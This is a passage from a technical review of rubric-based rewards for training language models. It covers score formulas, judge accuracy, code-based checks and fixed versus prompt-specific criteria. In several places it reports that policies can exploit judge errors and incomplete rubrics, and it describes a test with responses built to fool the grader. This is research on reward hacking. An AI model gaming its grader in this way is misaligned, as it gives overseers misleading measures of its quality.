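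Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a criterion's weight when the answers in a group differ only on that criterion, so weights matter only when answers differ on several criteria. If three answers are perfect and the fourth misses only the Optional criterion, their rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, and the fourth answer gets −1.73 after the division. If the fourth answer misses only the dose instead, its reward falls to 0.81, but it still gets −1.73.

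This may partly explain why the categories made so little difference in the experiment where Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing the pitfalls. Training with the full rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for only the Essential criteria and 38.8% for rubrics without category labels. The additional criteria seem to have helped, but labeling their importance did not. The 1.6-point gap between the full and unlabeled rubrics could also be chance, since another of their comparisons reports 35.9% for what appears to be the same training as with the full rubrics.

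### Hard rules

If some failures should outweigh everything else, the formula can say so directly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, introduced a system called ReVeR in October 2026. As in *OpenRubrics*, its generator divides the criteria into hard rules and principles. A response either meets a hard rule or does not, while the judge scores each principle from 0 to 100. The total score is

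score = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always less than 1, so a response that meets more hard rules always scores higher, and the principles only affect the ranking of responses that meet the same number.

The table applies this method to the four bicarbonate answers. The two Essential criteria count as hard rules and the other five as principles. Each principle scores 100 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

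| Answer | Weighted average | After GRPO's scaling | Hard rules first | After GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | +1.05 | 2.99 | +1.18 |
| Recommends 150, less complete | 0.81 | +0.30 | 2.59 | +0.59 |
| Recommends 400, otherwise perfect | 0.81 | +0.30 | 1.99 | −0.30 |
| Recommends all 780 | 0.32 | −1.65 | 1.20 | −1.47 |

Training now discourages the answer that recommends 400. The disadvantage is that the hard rules must be correct and important enough to deserve their priority. If the reference answer were wrong about 150, an answer that gave a different dose would still be penalized, and no other merit could make up for it. Similarly, an excellent essay one word over a strict limit would lose to a dull one within it.

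The principles are a fairly weak tie-breaker. Liu and Wang scored pairs of responses from several benchmarks that label the better response in each pair. About 41% of the pairs tied on the hard rules, and in those pairs the principles favored the better response only 58–59% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a still stricter rule. Its system, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images. A response gets a reward of zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. The answer that recommends 400 and the one that recommends 780 would both get zero, so the model could no longer learn from the reward that the second is worse. If every response in a group failed an essential criterion, the group would provide no training signal.

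RLR³ also stretches scores that are close together so that GRPO can distinguish between the responses. For example, if the responses in a group score between 0.92 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference text, all above the passing threshold, RLR³ spreads these scores over the range from 0.5 to 1. Combined with the rule about partly met criteria, this can be harsh. A response with the lowest score in its group on two essential criteria would get 0.5 on both and receive no reward, even if both original scores were above 0.9.

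A grader can also compare answers without letting a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared how people and language models grade essays. When they combined scores on separate criteria, they counted one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. By this rule, neither of the bicarbonate answers that scored 0.81 is better than the other. Huynh and colleagues found that cautious rules of this kind tended to reduce agreement between human and model graders.

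### How often is a verdict wrong?

No formula for combining verdicts can correct for a judge that gets them wrong. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual verdicts. For each verdict, the judge received an instruction, a language model's response and a criterion that a person had written or checked.

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. They had four models grade whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then graded the remaining criteria again, one at a time. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' explanations and gave their own verdicts. Pan and colleagues kept the 1,452 cases on which these two agreed as the hard set and discarded the others.

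The table gives the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response met and on criteria it did not meet, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3 |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8 |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the hard set. Judges are more accurate than this in ordinary use, because the test leaves out all the cases on which the four models agreed from the start. The answers counted as correct are also uncertain, since people who checked 160 of them agreed with 85.0%. The score for o3 is probably too high because o3 helped determine the hard set's answers.

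Newer judges still make mistakes. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, compared model judges' verdicts with those of human experts on PRBench, a set of law and finance tasks with criteria written by experts. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts on 81.6% of the sampled verdicts, Claude Opus 5 on 82.9% and gpt-oss-120b on 72.2%.

How researchers ask for a verdict matters about as much as which judge they choose. Pan and colleagues had two models grade a sample of their cases in four ways.

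| Method | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist at once, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist at once, explanations first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion at a time, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion at a time, explanation first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Both changes improved accuracy but take more computation. Gunjal and colleagues did get their best results from a judge that read the whole rubric at once, but that judge gave only an overall rating, which can be reasonable even if the judge would get some individual criteria wrong.

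Separate questions also helped less in the essay study by Huynh and colleagues. They measured how similarly two graders ranked the same essays, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the quality of the ideas in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.46 when it graded all the aspects together and 0.47 when it graded them separately. Adding background information and three example essays to the separate questions raised it to 0.55. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with people was 0.55 or 0.56 with all three methods.

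Some judges are also more lenient than others. When Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses using whole checklists and no explanations, GPT-5.1 gave an overall score of 55% and GPT-4o gave 80%. When the judges graded one criterion at a time and wrote an explanation before each verdict, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Such differences are serious for a benchmark, but leniency does no harm in GRPO if it raises every reward in the group equally, because the group average rises by the same amount. Errors that favor some responses over others affect training, and a policy can learn to produce responses that trigger them.

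### Using code where possible

The judges in *RubricEval* often misjudged criteria that a program could check. GPT-4o was right about 61.3% of the criteria on the order of items, compared with 71.2% of all criteria. Three of the four judges that Pan and colleagues examined in detail did worse on format structure than on criteria overall, although the difference for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.1 points.

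Liu and Wang give an example in which a user wants a college recommendation that contains the letter *p* at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR and the earlier system Rubric-ARM both generated a criterion for the letter count. ReVeR's judge can run Python programs, so it counted the letters and chose the right response in all six trials. Rubric-ARM's judge could only read the responses, and it chose the wrong one in all three trials, whichever response came first.

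In a larger test with pairs of responses to instructions that a program can check, ReVeR picked the better response 81.4% of the time and Rubric-ARM 70.8%. The small model on which ReVeR is based scored only 70.7% before training, even with access to Python, so that access doesn't fully explain the difference. The model had to learn to write useful criteria and to use programs well.

Viswanathan and colleagues combine code with a judge in a simpler way. For each criterion, the judge gives a score from 0 to 100. If a model is highly confident that a program can check the criterion exactly, it writes one that returns 0 or 100, and the criterion's score is then the average of the two. If the program returns 0 because it counts 13 letters instead of the required 15, but the judge gives 90, the response gets 45 for a criterion it clearly fails. Averaging also lets the judge partly correct a program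 that checks the wrong thing, as in the garbled Spanish translation.

Training with both programs and the judge worked best on FollowBench, raising the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, compared with 73.6% for programs alone and 73.8% for the judge alone. The gain from adding programs came mainly from constraints on content. On format constraints, where programs should be most useful, the judge alone did better, with 68.7% compared with 64.0% for both. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from a model without any training in following instructions, adding programs to the judge lowered the score from 55.3% to 51.7%.

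RLR³ assigns each criterion to either a program or a judge. For a criterion that a program can check, such as whether the response gives the right time, a language model copies the relevant value out of the response and a program compares it with the correct value. Yu and colleagues don't let the model reduce a complicated judgment to "true" for the program to check, because the result would then depend only on the model's opinion.

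They also hide the correct value from the model that does the copying, because it might copy that value even if the response never gives it. Neither this model nor the judge sees the image, because either might work out the answer from it and credit the response with that answer.

Yu and colleagues tested these precautions with 1,000 deliberately bad responses. Some discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, and others were designed to fool the grader. The table shows how often the grader gave undeserved credit.

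| Setup | No final answer (%) | Designed to fool the grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal RLR³ | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Without programs | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| With access to the image | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| With access to the correct values | 15.7 | 22.4 |

All four setups were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so testing only on those would not have revealed these differences. Even the normal setup misjudged almost a fifth of the responses designed to fool it.

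On ordinary responses, the grader got 71.7% of criteria right before Yu and colleagues trained it on the combined verdicts of several stronger models, and 95.0% afterwards. They then used it to train a model with 30 billion parameters on three sets of questions. That model's average score on 15 visual tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when it was trained with a reward for the final answer alone.

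### Asking the judge more than once

When no program can check a criterion, researchers can ask the judge several times, because its output is partly random and its verdict on the same response can change. Yin and colleagues had three judges each grade the same 100 PRBench answers four times. The total score varied for 24% of the answers with GPT-6 Astra, 38% with Claude Opus 5 and 60% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

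Averaging reduces this noise. When Viswanathan and colleagues averaged fewer than their usual 25 scores for each criterion, their trained models did about as well on two tests of instruction following but gained less consistently on FollowBench. ReVeR's average accuracy at picking the better response rose from 68.1% to 73.5% when its judge graded each response five times.

Yin and colleagues also use repeated verdicts to find criteria that a judge can't apply consistently. Suppose two of four responses pass a criterion and two fail. If the judge repeats each verdict five times, the responses might pass 5, 5, 0 and 0 times, which indicates a real difference, or 3, 3, 2 and 2 times, in which case the original difference was mostly luck.

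To distinguish these cases, Yin and colleagues divide the variance of the verdicts into two parts. If q is the probability that the judge passes a particular response, then

variance of verdicts = variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q)

The first part reflects differences between responses, and the second reflects the judge's inconsistency. If the pass rates above are exact, the parts are 0.25 and 0 in the first case, and 0.01 and 0.24 in the second. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so grading each response only once can't distinguish them.

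The share of the total that comes from differences between responses is φ. When the judge gives K verdicts per response, the reliability of their average is

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

In the second case, φ is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. With five verdicts, ρ is 0.17, so about five-sixths of the variation in the averages is still noise.

A group of 16 responses is too small to measure φ exactly, so Yin and colleagues use a *beta-binomial model*. In this model, the values of q follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and the number of passes for each response depends on its q. They start by assuming that φ is probably low, update this with the observed passes, and calculate the probability that ρ is at least ½. If that probability is below 0.55, they ignore the criterion for that group, unless the criterion has a very large weight or there is too little evidence.

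With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training on HealthBench. Filtering raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 46.2% to 49.7%, and that of a larger one from 69.7% to 74.3%. The policies trained without the filter also learned from averages of five verdicts, so the gain came from the filtering rather than the averaging. Experts preferred the smaller policy's answers when it was trained with filtering for 72 of 100 HealthBench questions, and when it was trained without filtering for 9.

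Setting the filter's threshold too high can lower the policy's score. At 0.40, the filter removed few criteria and the smaller policy scored 46.7%. At 0.70, it removed about a quarter of the criteria and the score fell to 44.6%, lower than without filtering.

A consistent judge can still be wrong, as Rubric-ARM's judge was about the letter *p*. Yin and colleagues found that a judge became more consistent when it always chose its most likely next word, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. They also report that filtering out unstable verdicts raised gpt-oss-120b's agreement with experts on PRBench from 72.2% to 95.9%. The removals can't explain the whole increase, because the judge had originally disagreed with the experts on almost 28% of the verdicts, and the filter removed only about 15% and left the rest unchanged. Some of the increase may come from how the experts labeled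 the verdicts. They did so separately for the two methods, and with the filter they could also say that a criterion should not count.

### Which judges benefit most from a rubric?

Small judges are cheaper to run, and Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics help them most. They took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 write a worse version of each. Judges of different sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10. Every judge gave the original the higher score more often when given a rubric, and the smaller judges improved the most.

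Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with four judges, each giving an overall rating either with or without the rubric. The table shows the policies' scores.

| Judge | Without rubric (%) | With rubric (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |

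The smallest Qwen judge gained 4.7 points and overtook the two larger ones. But the benefit doesn't shrink steadily with size, since the 14-billion-parameter judge gained only 0.1 points. Gunjal and colleagues also say that rubrics make the results more consistent across judges. Scores span 2.9 points when training uses rubrics and 3.4 points when it doesn't, but excluding the smallest judge would reduce the second span to only half a point.

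## Do prompt-specific criteria train better models than fixed ones?

Policies are usually better when the judge has a rubric, but one short list used for every prompt would be easier to write than thousands of separate rubrics. Several groups have trained copies of the same model both ways. Prompt-specific criteria usually produced better models, most clearly on prompts with several explicit requirements. They had little or no advantage on tests of general quality. In medicine, 29 shared criteria worked at least as well as model-written ones, as long as a model selected the relevant ones for each prompt.

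### Checklists against four fixed aspects

Viswanathan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each instruction, used several methods to decide which answer was better, and trained a separate copy of the model with DPO on each method's choices. For the fixed criteria, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated each answer from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The same 72B model also graded answers with the checklists in one method and without them in another. Two other methods used the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM.

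IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet explicit requirements. For FollowBench, the table gives the percentage of answers that met every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests, and a judge compares each whole answer with one from a version of GPT-4. For these two, the table gives win rates, adjusted for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

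| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Four fixed aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 or 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
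| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five tests. They beat the four fixed aspects by about 4 points on IFEval and InFoBench, but by only 0.5 points on Arena-Hard. The fixed aspects did better on AlpacaEval. Skywork scored highest on both general tests. Its lead over the checklists on AlpacaEval is 4.4 points with the adjustment for length and 8.6 without it, so some of the 8.6-point lead probably came from longer answers.

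Two averages in the paper don't match the scores behind them. Skywork's four IFEval scores average 76.4, but the paper gives 76.0. The more important mismatch is in the FollowBench result for the fixed aspects, which the paper gives as 72.6, although the scores for the test's five difficulty levels average 70.1. Three of those five scores are identical to the ones for the judge without a checklist, which suggests a copying error. If 72.6 is right, the fixed aspects improved the model slightly on FollowBench instead of making it worse, but the checklists did better either way.

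The checklists helped most when a prompt had many constraints. The share of answers that met every constraint rose from 54.4% to 61.8% at FollowBench's hardest level, but only from 87.4% to 88.6% at its easiest. The checklists also helped especially with constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when explaining how economic data might affect the US central bank's decisions. Scores on these constraints rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with the checklists and fell to 52.8% with Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction, while other rewards may let it attend to only part.

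The larger model's strength can't explain the checklists' advantage over the fixed aspects, because the same model graded answers for both. Access to the larger model's knowledge wasn't enough to improve the small model, since training the small model to imitate the larger one's answers lowered its scores on all five tests.

The amount of grading is harder to rule out as an explanation. The large model gave 25 scores from 0 to 100 for each checklist criterion, while the fixed aspects had only five possible ratings each. Finer scores make it easier to tell which of two similar answers is better. But the judge without a checklist also gave 25 scores from 0 to 100, and the model trained on its choices did worse than the checklist-trained model on every test.

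### One requirement on every checklist

The checklists were not entirely prompt-specific. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They don't show an example, but if the criteria were that a text covers several effects of dyspraxia and flows logically, an outline might satisfy both without telling the user much.

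To prevent this, they gave every checklist the universal requirement that a response should address the request directly and suit its tone. This requirement has the maximum weight of 100, and the judge's instructions repeat it every time the judge grades a criterion. Another group had a similar problem in 2023, when it trained models with a reward model that takes written instructions. It responded by giving the reward model three hand-picked instructions in every case.

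A generator that reads one prompt tends to list what is unusual about that prompt, and can easily omit qualities that almost all good answers share, such as responding to the request. A fixed criterion is a simple way to fill that gap. The researchers published no test scores for training without the universal requirement, so its contribution is unknown. But the judge without a checklist used nearly the same prompt as the judge with one, and probably applied the same general standards. Adding the specific criteria to those standards raised the trained model's InFoBench score from 76.1 to 84.1, so most of the benefit from training did not come from the general standards.

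Checklists also do worse on safety. RewardBench contains pairs of responses in which one is labeled as better. In its safety category, the checklists identified the better response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. This is likely because a checklist drawn from a request favors responses that fulfill it, even when the request is dangerous. If someone asks for instructions for making a weapon, a refusal fails most of the criteria. The universal requirement to address the request directly does not correct this. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not a substitute for safety training. A fixed criterion about harm, like the principles in *Constitutional AI*, would be an obvious addition, but they did not test one.

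The checklists were also less accurate than Skywork in RewardBench's other reported categories, including reasoning, where they scored 88.5% and Skywork 98.1%. Yet the model trained with them was better at following instructions. For RewardBench, the generator wrote the checklists from the prompt alone, which may have lowered their accuracy. Still, many papers on rubrics report how accurately a method picks the better response, and that is an unreliable guide to how well it will work for training a policy.

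*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats general principles as a *prior*, an assumption about which criteria matter before anyone has seen the prompt. The rubric generator then revises this prior for each prompt. The resulting rubric is only an estimate, and the survey describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle estimate. In these terms, the universal requirement keeps part of the prior in every rubric in case the estimate is poor.

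Developers can also keep the criteria specific and fix only their weights. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, grades each response on several dimensions. In one version, the judge generates new weights for the dimensions along with each task's criteria, while the other uses the same weights for every task. Across three models, the fixed weights led to safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that their policies did no worse without labels for the criteria's importance, so the content of the criteria seems to matter more than how precisely a model weights them.

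### Generic criteria in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested fixed criteria with GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Their generic list had four criteria with equal weights:

- The response contains no factual errors.
- It answers all essential parts of the question in enough detail.
- It is concise.
- It meets the user's practical needs.

They report that this list of generic criteria trained worse policies than the prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that answers to it typically contain. The paper concludes that effective training *requires* prompt-specific rubrics, but the experiment can't support that claim because the two lists also differ in other ways.

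One difference is that the prompt-specific rubrics grade more finely than the fixed list. The list's four equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only five rewards (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so many responses in a GRPO group will tie. Ties should be rarer with the prompt-specific rubrics, which have more criteria and several different weights. A fixed list of 20 narrow criteria might have done better than the list of four.

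The other difference is access to reference answers. The prompt-specific rubric for the bicarbonate question included the recommended dose, taken from a reference answer. With the generic list, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to check the response for factual errors without seeing the right dose. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) warn in *PReMISE* that vague rubrics have this weakness, because a judge told to look for a "helpful and factual" response can reward a polished one with invented facts.

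Another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. In every case, the judge gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows the policies' HealthBench scores.

| | No rubric (%) | Prompt-specific rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9 | 32.0 |
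| With reference answer | 31.7 | 35.9 |

In the top row, the rubric added 8.1 points even though neither method had a reference answer. (The paper elsewhere gives 32.4% for what appears to be the same training.) Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric added nearly as much. The best result came from using the reference answer to write the rubric, so the benefits of rubrics and reference answers partly overlap.

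A stronger model wrote these rubrics, so it might have passed some of its medical knowledge to the policy through them. But rubrics from the much weaker Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the policy, worked almost as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a list of specific things to check. This experiment did not include the generic list, though, so it can't show how much of the gain a good fixed list would have achieved.

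*ARES* (2026) compares the rewards more evenly, using the same questions and GRPO setup for each. One judge received no criteria, another used a general rubric with criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, a third compared responses with a reference answer, and a fourth used rubrics written for each question and its reference answer. The question-specific rubrics gave the best average across the benchmarks, but the general rubric did better on HealthBench and WritingBench. The comparison with reference answers did best on HealthBench, with a score of 50.13.

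The HealthBench result is the opposite of what Gunjal and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The difference may depend on how well the judge can apply a general standard. If it knows enough medicine to recognize an incomplete answer, "completeness" may be the only criterion it needs. But generic criteria such as accuracy or clarity can't easily express arbitrary requirements. *ARES* gives the example of instructions that combine limits on length, format, language and keywords. A judge can learn only from the prompt that a user wanted exactly three paragraphs, and a specific criterion makes that requirement harder to overlook.

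### Choosing from 29 shared criteria

*Health-SCORE* tests a compromise between using one list of criteria for every prompt and writing a new list for each. Its researchers distilled 29 shared criteria, each from a group of similar ones that physicians had written for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes. For each new prompt, a language model rates the relevance of all 29 from 1 to 5 and keeps the high-scoring ones, 11.5 on average. A response gains a point for each positive criterion it satisfies and loses one for each negative criterion it satisfies, such as giving harmful advice. The reward is the average score across the selected criteria, weighted equally.

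The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GRPO and tested them with the physicians' original criteria. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on held-out health data conversations.

| Criteria used in training | Average number per prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One general criterion about following instructions | 1 | 27.8 |
| All 29 shared criteria | 29 | 5.1 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 for each prompt | 7.8 | 32.1 |
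| Relevant ones from the 29 | 11.5 | 34.5 |

The same 29 criteria gave the best result in the table when a model selected among them, and nearly the worst possible result when it didn't. Selection matters because some of the criteria don't suit every conversation. One says that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", and others call for tests, imaging and preventive screening. In one conversation, a user describes a child's ear infection and the treatment the pediatrician prescribed, and asks only for the information in the format of a clinical note. A response that satisfied all 29 criteria would have to invent a second treatment and several tests. Before training, Qwen3-32B already invented such details, including signs of an inflamed eardrum, and its response scored −0.25. After training with the selected criteria, it kept to the facts and scored 0.82.

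Training with the selected criteria also beat training with a fixed list of HealthBench's five axes, and was competitive with training on the physicians' own prompt-specific criteria. So it seems possible to reuse the wording of criteria, as long as the choice of criteria depends on the prompt. ArmoRM similarly reweights its ratings for each prompt. Its weaker results on IFEval and FollowBench show that selection helps only if the available criteria include what the prompt calls for. Clinical notes raise the same few issues again and again, unlike users' instructions in general.

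The comparison with GPT-4.1's criteria was not quite fair, because the 29 criteria came from physicians, while GPT-4.1 had only the prompt. The physicians' work on the test conversations may have influenced the 29 criteria. Two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, 10% of the total, so there were about 5,000 assignments. The health data theme's 477 conversations average 10.5 criteria each, which also makes about 5,000. This suggests that the researchers condensed the 29 criteria from all the conversations, including those they held out for testing. With so few conversations, a gap of 2.4 points could also be partly chance.

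The results on a different benchmark, CSEDB, are therefore more convincing. This Chinese medical test has its own criteria for safety and effectiveness, and training on the selected criteria gave the best scores for both model sizes. The training also shortened answers, so the higher scores didn't come from length. Final answers in the health data tests averaged 364 tokens (words or pieces of words) after this training, compared with 683 before training and 425 after training on the physicians' criteria.

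The policy also saw the criteria in its instructions during training, so its score with all 29 may have been so low partly because a small model was following irrelevant instructions. Irrelevant criteria hurt larger models less. Using only the relevant ones raised the score by 29 points for Qwen3-8B, 14 for Qwen3-32B, and 11 for GPT-5, which the researchers did not train but gave the criteria as instructions.

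### Feedback on research papers

A fixed list can be worse than no list. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to identify weaknesses in research papers and suggest revisions. They first trained it on examples based on real reviews and author replies, then used GRPO with three different rewards. For the prompt-specific version, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each weakness in each paper after seeing the policy's attempts and two reference answers. A response that broke one of the rubric's hard rules got zero. GPT-5.4 also judged the results.

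| Reward | Claims: accuracy | Claims: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge's direct rating | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric lowered three of the four scores. In every column, the fixed rubric trails the direct rating by more than the direct rating trails the prompt-specific rubric. A judge that rates a response directly can still detect that a suggested experiment makes no sense for the paper. With a list that applies to any paper, it may give credit for a detailed but useless suggestion. The prompt-specific rubric's lead over the fixed rubric therefore overstates what specific criteria add. Compared with the direct rating, they added 2.7 to 5.2 points.

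Even that smaller gain has other possible explanations. The prompt-specific rubrics drew on reference answers. GPT-5.4 also helped prepare the training data, wrote the rubrics and graded responses during training before it judged the results, so the policy may have learned any biases GPT-5.4 has about peer review. People compared the finished model with other systems on 200 cases and narrowly preferred it to GPT-5.1, but they didn't compare it with the versions trained with other rewards.

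Fixed criteria don't always do this badly. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, training with UltraFeedback's four aspects produced a better model on InFoBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval than training with a judge that had no checklist. How well fixed criteria do depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose, and researchers have less reason to refine a baseline they expect to do worse.

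### Do the tests favor rubrics?

Many of these tests resemble the training. On HealthBench, a policy that learns to cover many specific items will score well even if a patient would find its answers no more useful. InFoBench also breaks each instruction into separate requirements. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that policies can exploit incomplete rubrics and judges' mistakes, so a higher rubric score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

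Tests that don't use rubrics show smaller gains. On HealthBench, which does use them, Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher than one trained on direct ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. These are relative gains, so 7% would raise a score of 40 to about 43. The two figures are hard to compare because the science policy learned from different prompts, but the GPQA-Diamond result is useful evidence because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for covering more points. The checklists' advantage over the fixed aspects also nearly disappeared on Arena-Hard, where a judge compared whole answers.

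Similarity between training and testing is not always an advantage, though. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rubrics from different sources by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with each set and keeping everything else constant. One set came from the benchmark itself and so matched the way it measured success, but that did not guarantee the best training. Rubrics written by Gemini led to the highest scores on GPQA (57.3) and on a test of searching for information. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's rubrics may be too coarse or cover too few aspects of an answer.

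The tests that resemble rubrics also measure something users care about. If someone asks for five things, an answer with all five is clearly better than one with three, but a judge that compares whole answers may miss the difference. The evidence for prompt-specific criteria is strongest for requests like this. There is weaker evidence that they improve answers in general.

The policies in these experiments were also small by the standards of 2026. Viswanathan and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters, Ma and colleagues used 8 billion, and the larger *Health-SCORE* policy had 32 billion. A stronger policy may already meet most explicit requirements, so specific criteria would help less. But it may also make subtler mistakes that a judge with a general list would miss, so specific criteria would help more. The results at two sizes in *Health-SCORE*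 don't settle this, but the selected criteria outperformed the fixed lists at both.

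## Do models write the criteria that experts would write?

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in these training experiments. Researchers have found large differences between model-written rubrics and those people wrote for the same prompts, and judges pick the better answer far more often when they use the human-written ones. In medicine, however, policies trained on model-written rubrics have done about as well as those trained on physicians' rubrics, at least when the model writing the rubrics saw a reference answer.

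### The same judge with two rubrics

*RubricBench*, from March 2026, has 1,147 prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. It draws the pairs from existing collections and includes only difficult ones. A pair qualified if the prompt had several requirements, some possibly unstated, if the worse answer looked better, or if the reasoning contained at least two distinct errors. The worse answer could look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

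Two annotators then independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

Each judge chose between the answers under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference. Guessing would score 50%.

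| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the other judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5. Replacing that rubric with the human one added another 22 to 28 points, and stronger judges gained almost as much from the switch as weaker ones. Two judges did worse than chance without a rubric, probably because the worse answer so often looks better.

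Human graders were also less accurate with generated rubrics. On 100 random pairs, they were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini wrote. Gemini, as the judge, scored 83% and 54%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the criteria, not the judge's ability to apply them.

More computation did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per prompt to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. The extra rubrics seem to omit the same criteria as the first ones. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. But Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

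The gap was widest on safety, where methods that generated their own rubrics were right on only 25–39% of pairs, compared with 89–95% for human rubrics. Like the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues, these rubrics tended to score answers that fulfilled a request higher than answers that rightly refused it.

### A request that nobody can fulfill

One user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". The annotators considered this unrealistic. Their rubric requires an answer to acknowledge that, define which queries it supports, and implement the conversion for those.

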